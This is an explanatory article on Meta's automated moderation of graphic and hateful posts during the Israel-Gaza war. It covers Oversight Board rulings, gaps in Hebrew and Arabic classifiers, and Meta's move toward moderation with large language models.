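In December 2023 the Oversight Board ruled on two videos that Meta had removed and then restored. One, on Instagram, showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. A classifier for graphic content, such as visible internal organs, had removed it. The case shows how an automated removal can go uncorrected, but not how well Meta detects hostile language.

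The user appealed, and Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. No person reviewed the video at either stage. After the Board took up the case, Meta decided it could not tell whether any organs were visible and restored the video with a warning screen.

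The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the video's removal, but if the classifier's score was high, the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. The appeal looks like the clearer failure, because a second automated decision based on the same kind of score will usually repeat the first one's mistake. Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds by 11 December, two months after the attack.

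The other video, on Facebook, showed an Israeli woman on 7 October begging her kidnappers not to kill her. This case was mainly about Meta's initial ban on footage of the moment of attack on visible victims. The Board agreed with the ban as a starting point because it protected hostages' safety and dignity, but found that Meta had been too slow to allow such footage in posts that condemned the kidnappings or called for the hostages' release. From about 20 October, Meta allowed such posts only from accounts on its "cross-check" list, which is supposed to protect selected users from mistaken removals. It did not allow them from other users until 16 November.

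The Board overturned both removals and accepted the warning screens, but criticised Meta for keeping the restored videos out of recommendations. Meta had improved on 2021 in one respect, by withholding the usual strikes against accounts when its software removed their copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules.

### The Hebrew classifier and Arabic dialects

A few weeks before the October attack, Meta (2023) had marked the recommendation for a Hebrew classifier as complete. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2023) welcomed the new tool. But the Journal then found that Meta was not using it on Instagram comments, because it did not have enough data for it to work properly, as The Intercept also reported. So while Meta was lowering thresholds in all languages, its Hebrew hostile speech classifier was not scoring those comments at all. (Meta also uses classifiers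 that work across languages, which may have caught some of them.)

Accuracy was also difficult to check in Hebrew. In August 2024 the Guardian reported that internal documents showed Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta replied that it measured accuracy in other ways, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

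BSR had suggested that Meta look into a classifier for specific Arabic dialects. Meta instead decided to use software to identify the dialect of each post, and in November 2024 it began sending posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. This might eventually improve the classifiers too, if those moderators' decisions become training labels. Meta said it expected fewer errors, but it does not appear to have published error rates from before and after the change.

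### Why Meta stopped work on tracking targets

BSR had also recommended that Meta track the prevalence of hateful posts against each protected group, such as Jews or Muslims. In its final update in December 2025, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented but dropped this one. It cited limited resources and capacity, and said that wider changes to its policies took priority over "granular assessments for specific protected characteristics".

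Two years earlier, Meta had given a more technical reason, that prevalence was difficult to measure in such detail. This is a real problem, because if a random sample contains 100 hateful posts and 10 of them attack Jews, a rise to 20 in the next sample could be due to chance. Meta would need much larger samples, at least in the countries and languages affected by a war. But with little extra work, reviewers could record the target of each post they find hateful, as HateDay's annotators did, and Meta could combine the results over several months.

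Meta's main critics published their criticisms before the final update, and none seems to have published a reply to it. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), an October letter from 12 organisations, accused Meta of removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. 7amleh's *Meta’s Role in Amplifying Harmful Content Against Palestinians During Genocide in Gaza* (2025) calls for fair classifiers and more investment in Hebrew moderation. Its evidence includes more than 2,000 harmful posts that people found by hand, and 2.5 million harmful Hebrew posts in 2024 that 7amleh's own AI tool detected.

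Most of the 2.5 million posts the tool counted could be false alarms if its precision is as low as that of the classifiers tested on random tweets. The posts found by hand are better evidence that Meta leaves some incitement online, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is because people went looking for them.

Some critics worry instead about antisemitism. In December 2025, US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) asked in their *Letter to Meta* why the company had stopped automatically removing clearly antisemitic posts. Their staff had found many such posts that Meta left up after two reviews. Both groups of critics could be right, and figures broken down by target would help show to what extent.

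### Other wars

Evidence from other conflicts mostly concerns missing tools. Internal documents from 2021 listed a lack of classifiers for languages other than English as one reason Meta's systems worked much less well outside the United States. New America's *Meta's Missteps* notes that the documents highlighted Ethiopia and Myanmar as high-risk places. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes internal reports that Facebook had failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

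The leaked material on Ukraine is about instructions to human moderators. The Intercept's *Facebook Tells Moderators to Allow Graphic Images of Russian Airstrikes* (2022) covers memos in which Facebook treated attacks on Ukrainian civilians as newsworthy, an exception that Palestinian activists said they had not received. There seems to be no public record of the thresholds or error rates of Meta's hostile speech classifiers in Ukrainian or Russian.

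### Higher thresholds and large language models

Meta has since moved in the opposite direction, saying in its report on 2025 that it now generally required "a much higher degree of confidence" before taking a post down and waited for user reports before acting on less severe violations (Meta, 2026). In countries at war or in crisis, it may still search for hateful posts without waiting for reports, as it did in Libya. The decision to declare a crisis therefore matters more, because it can determine whether Meta uses a classifier to look for hateful posts at all.

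Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in one quarter of 2025. The total was hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. Precision and recall for each language in the region would be more useful during a war.

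In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation in 98% of the languages people speak online, according to Aswad, Carozza and colleagues in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Such models could ease the shortage of training data that kept the Hebrew classifier out of use, though Meta would still need labelled Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic posts to test them.

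In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), the Oversight Board welcomes the possible benefits of Meta's LLM moderation system for less widely used languages and for human reviewers' mental health. But it questions whether the system can be trusted to protect human rights in a crisis, and wants independent oversight and data on the system's performance. The Board has had early, confidential access to the system and is now collecting public comments for a report, including on how to test and audit such models.
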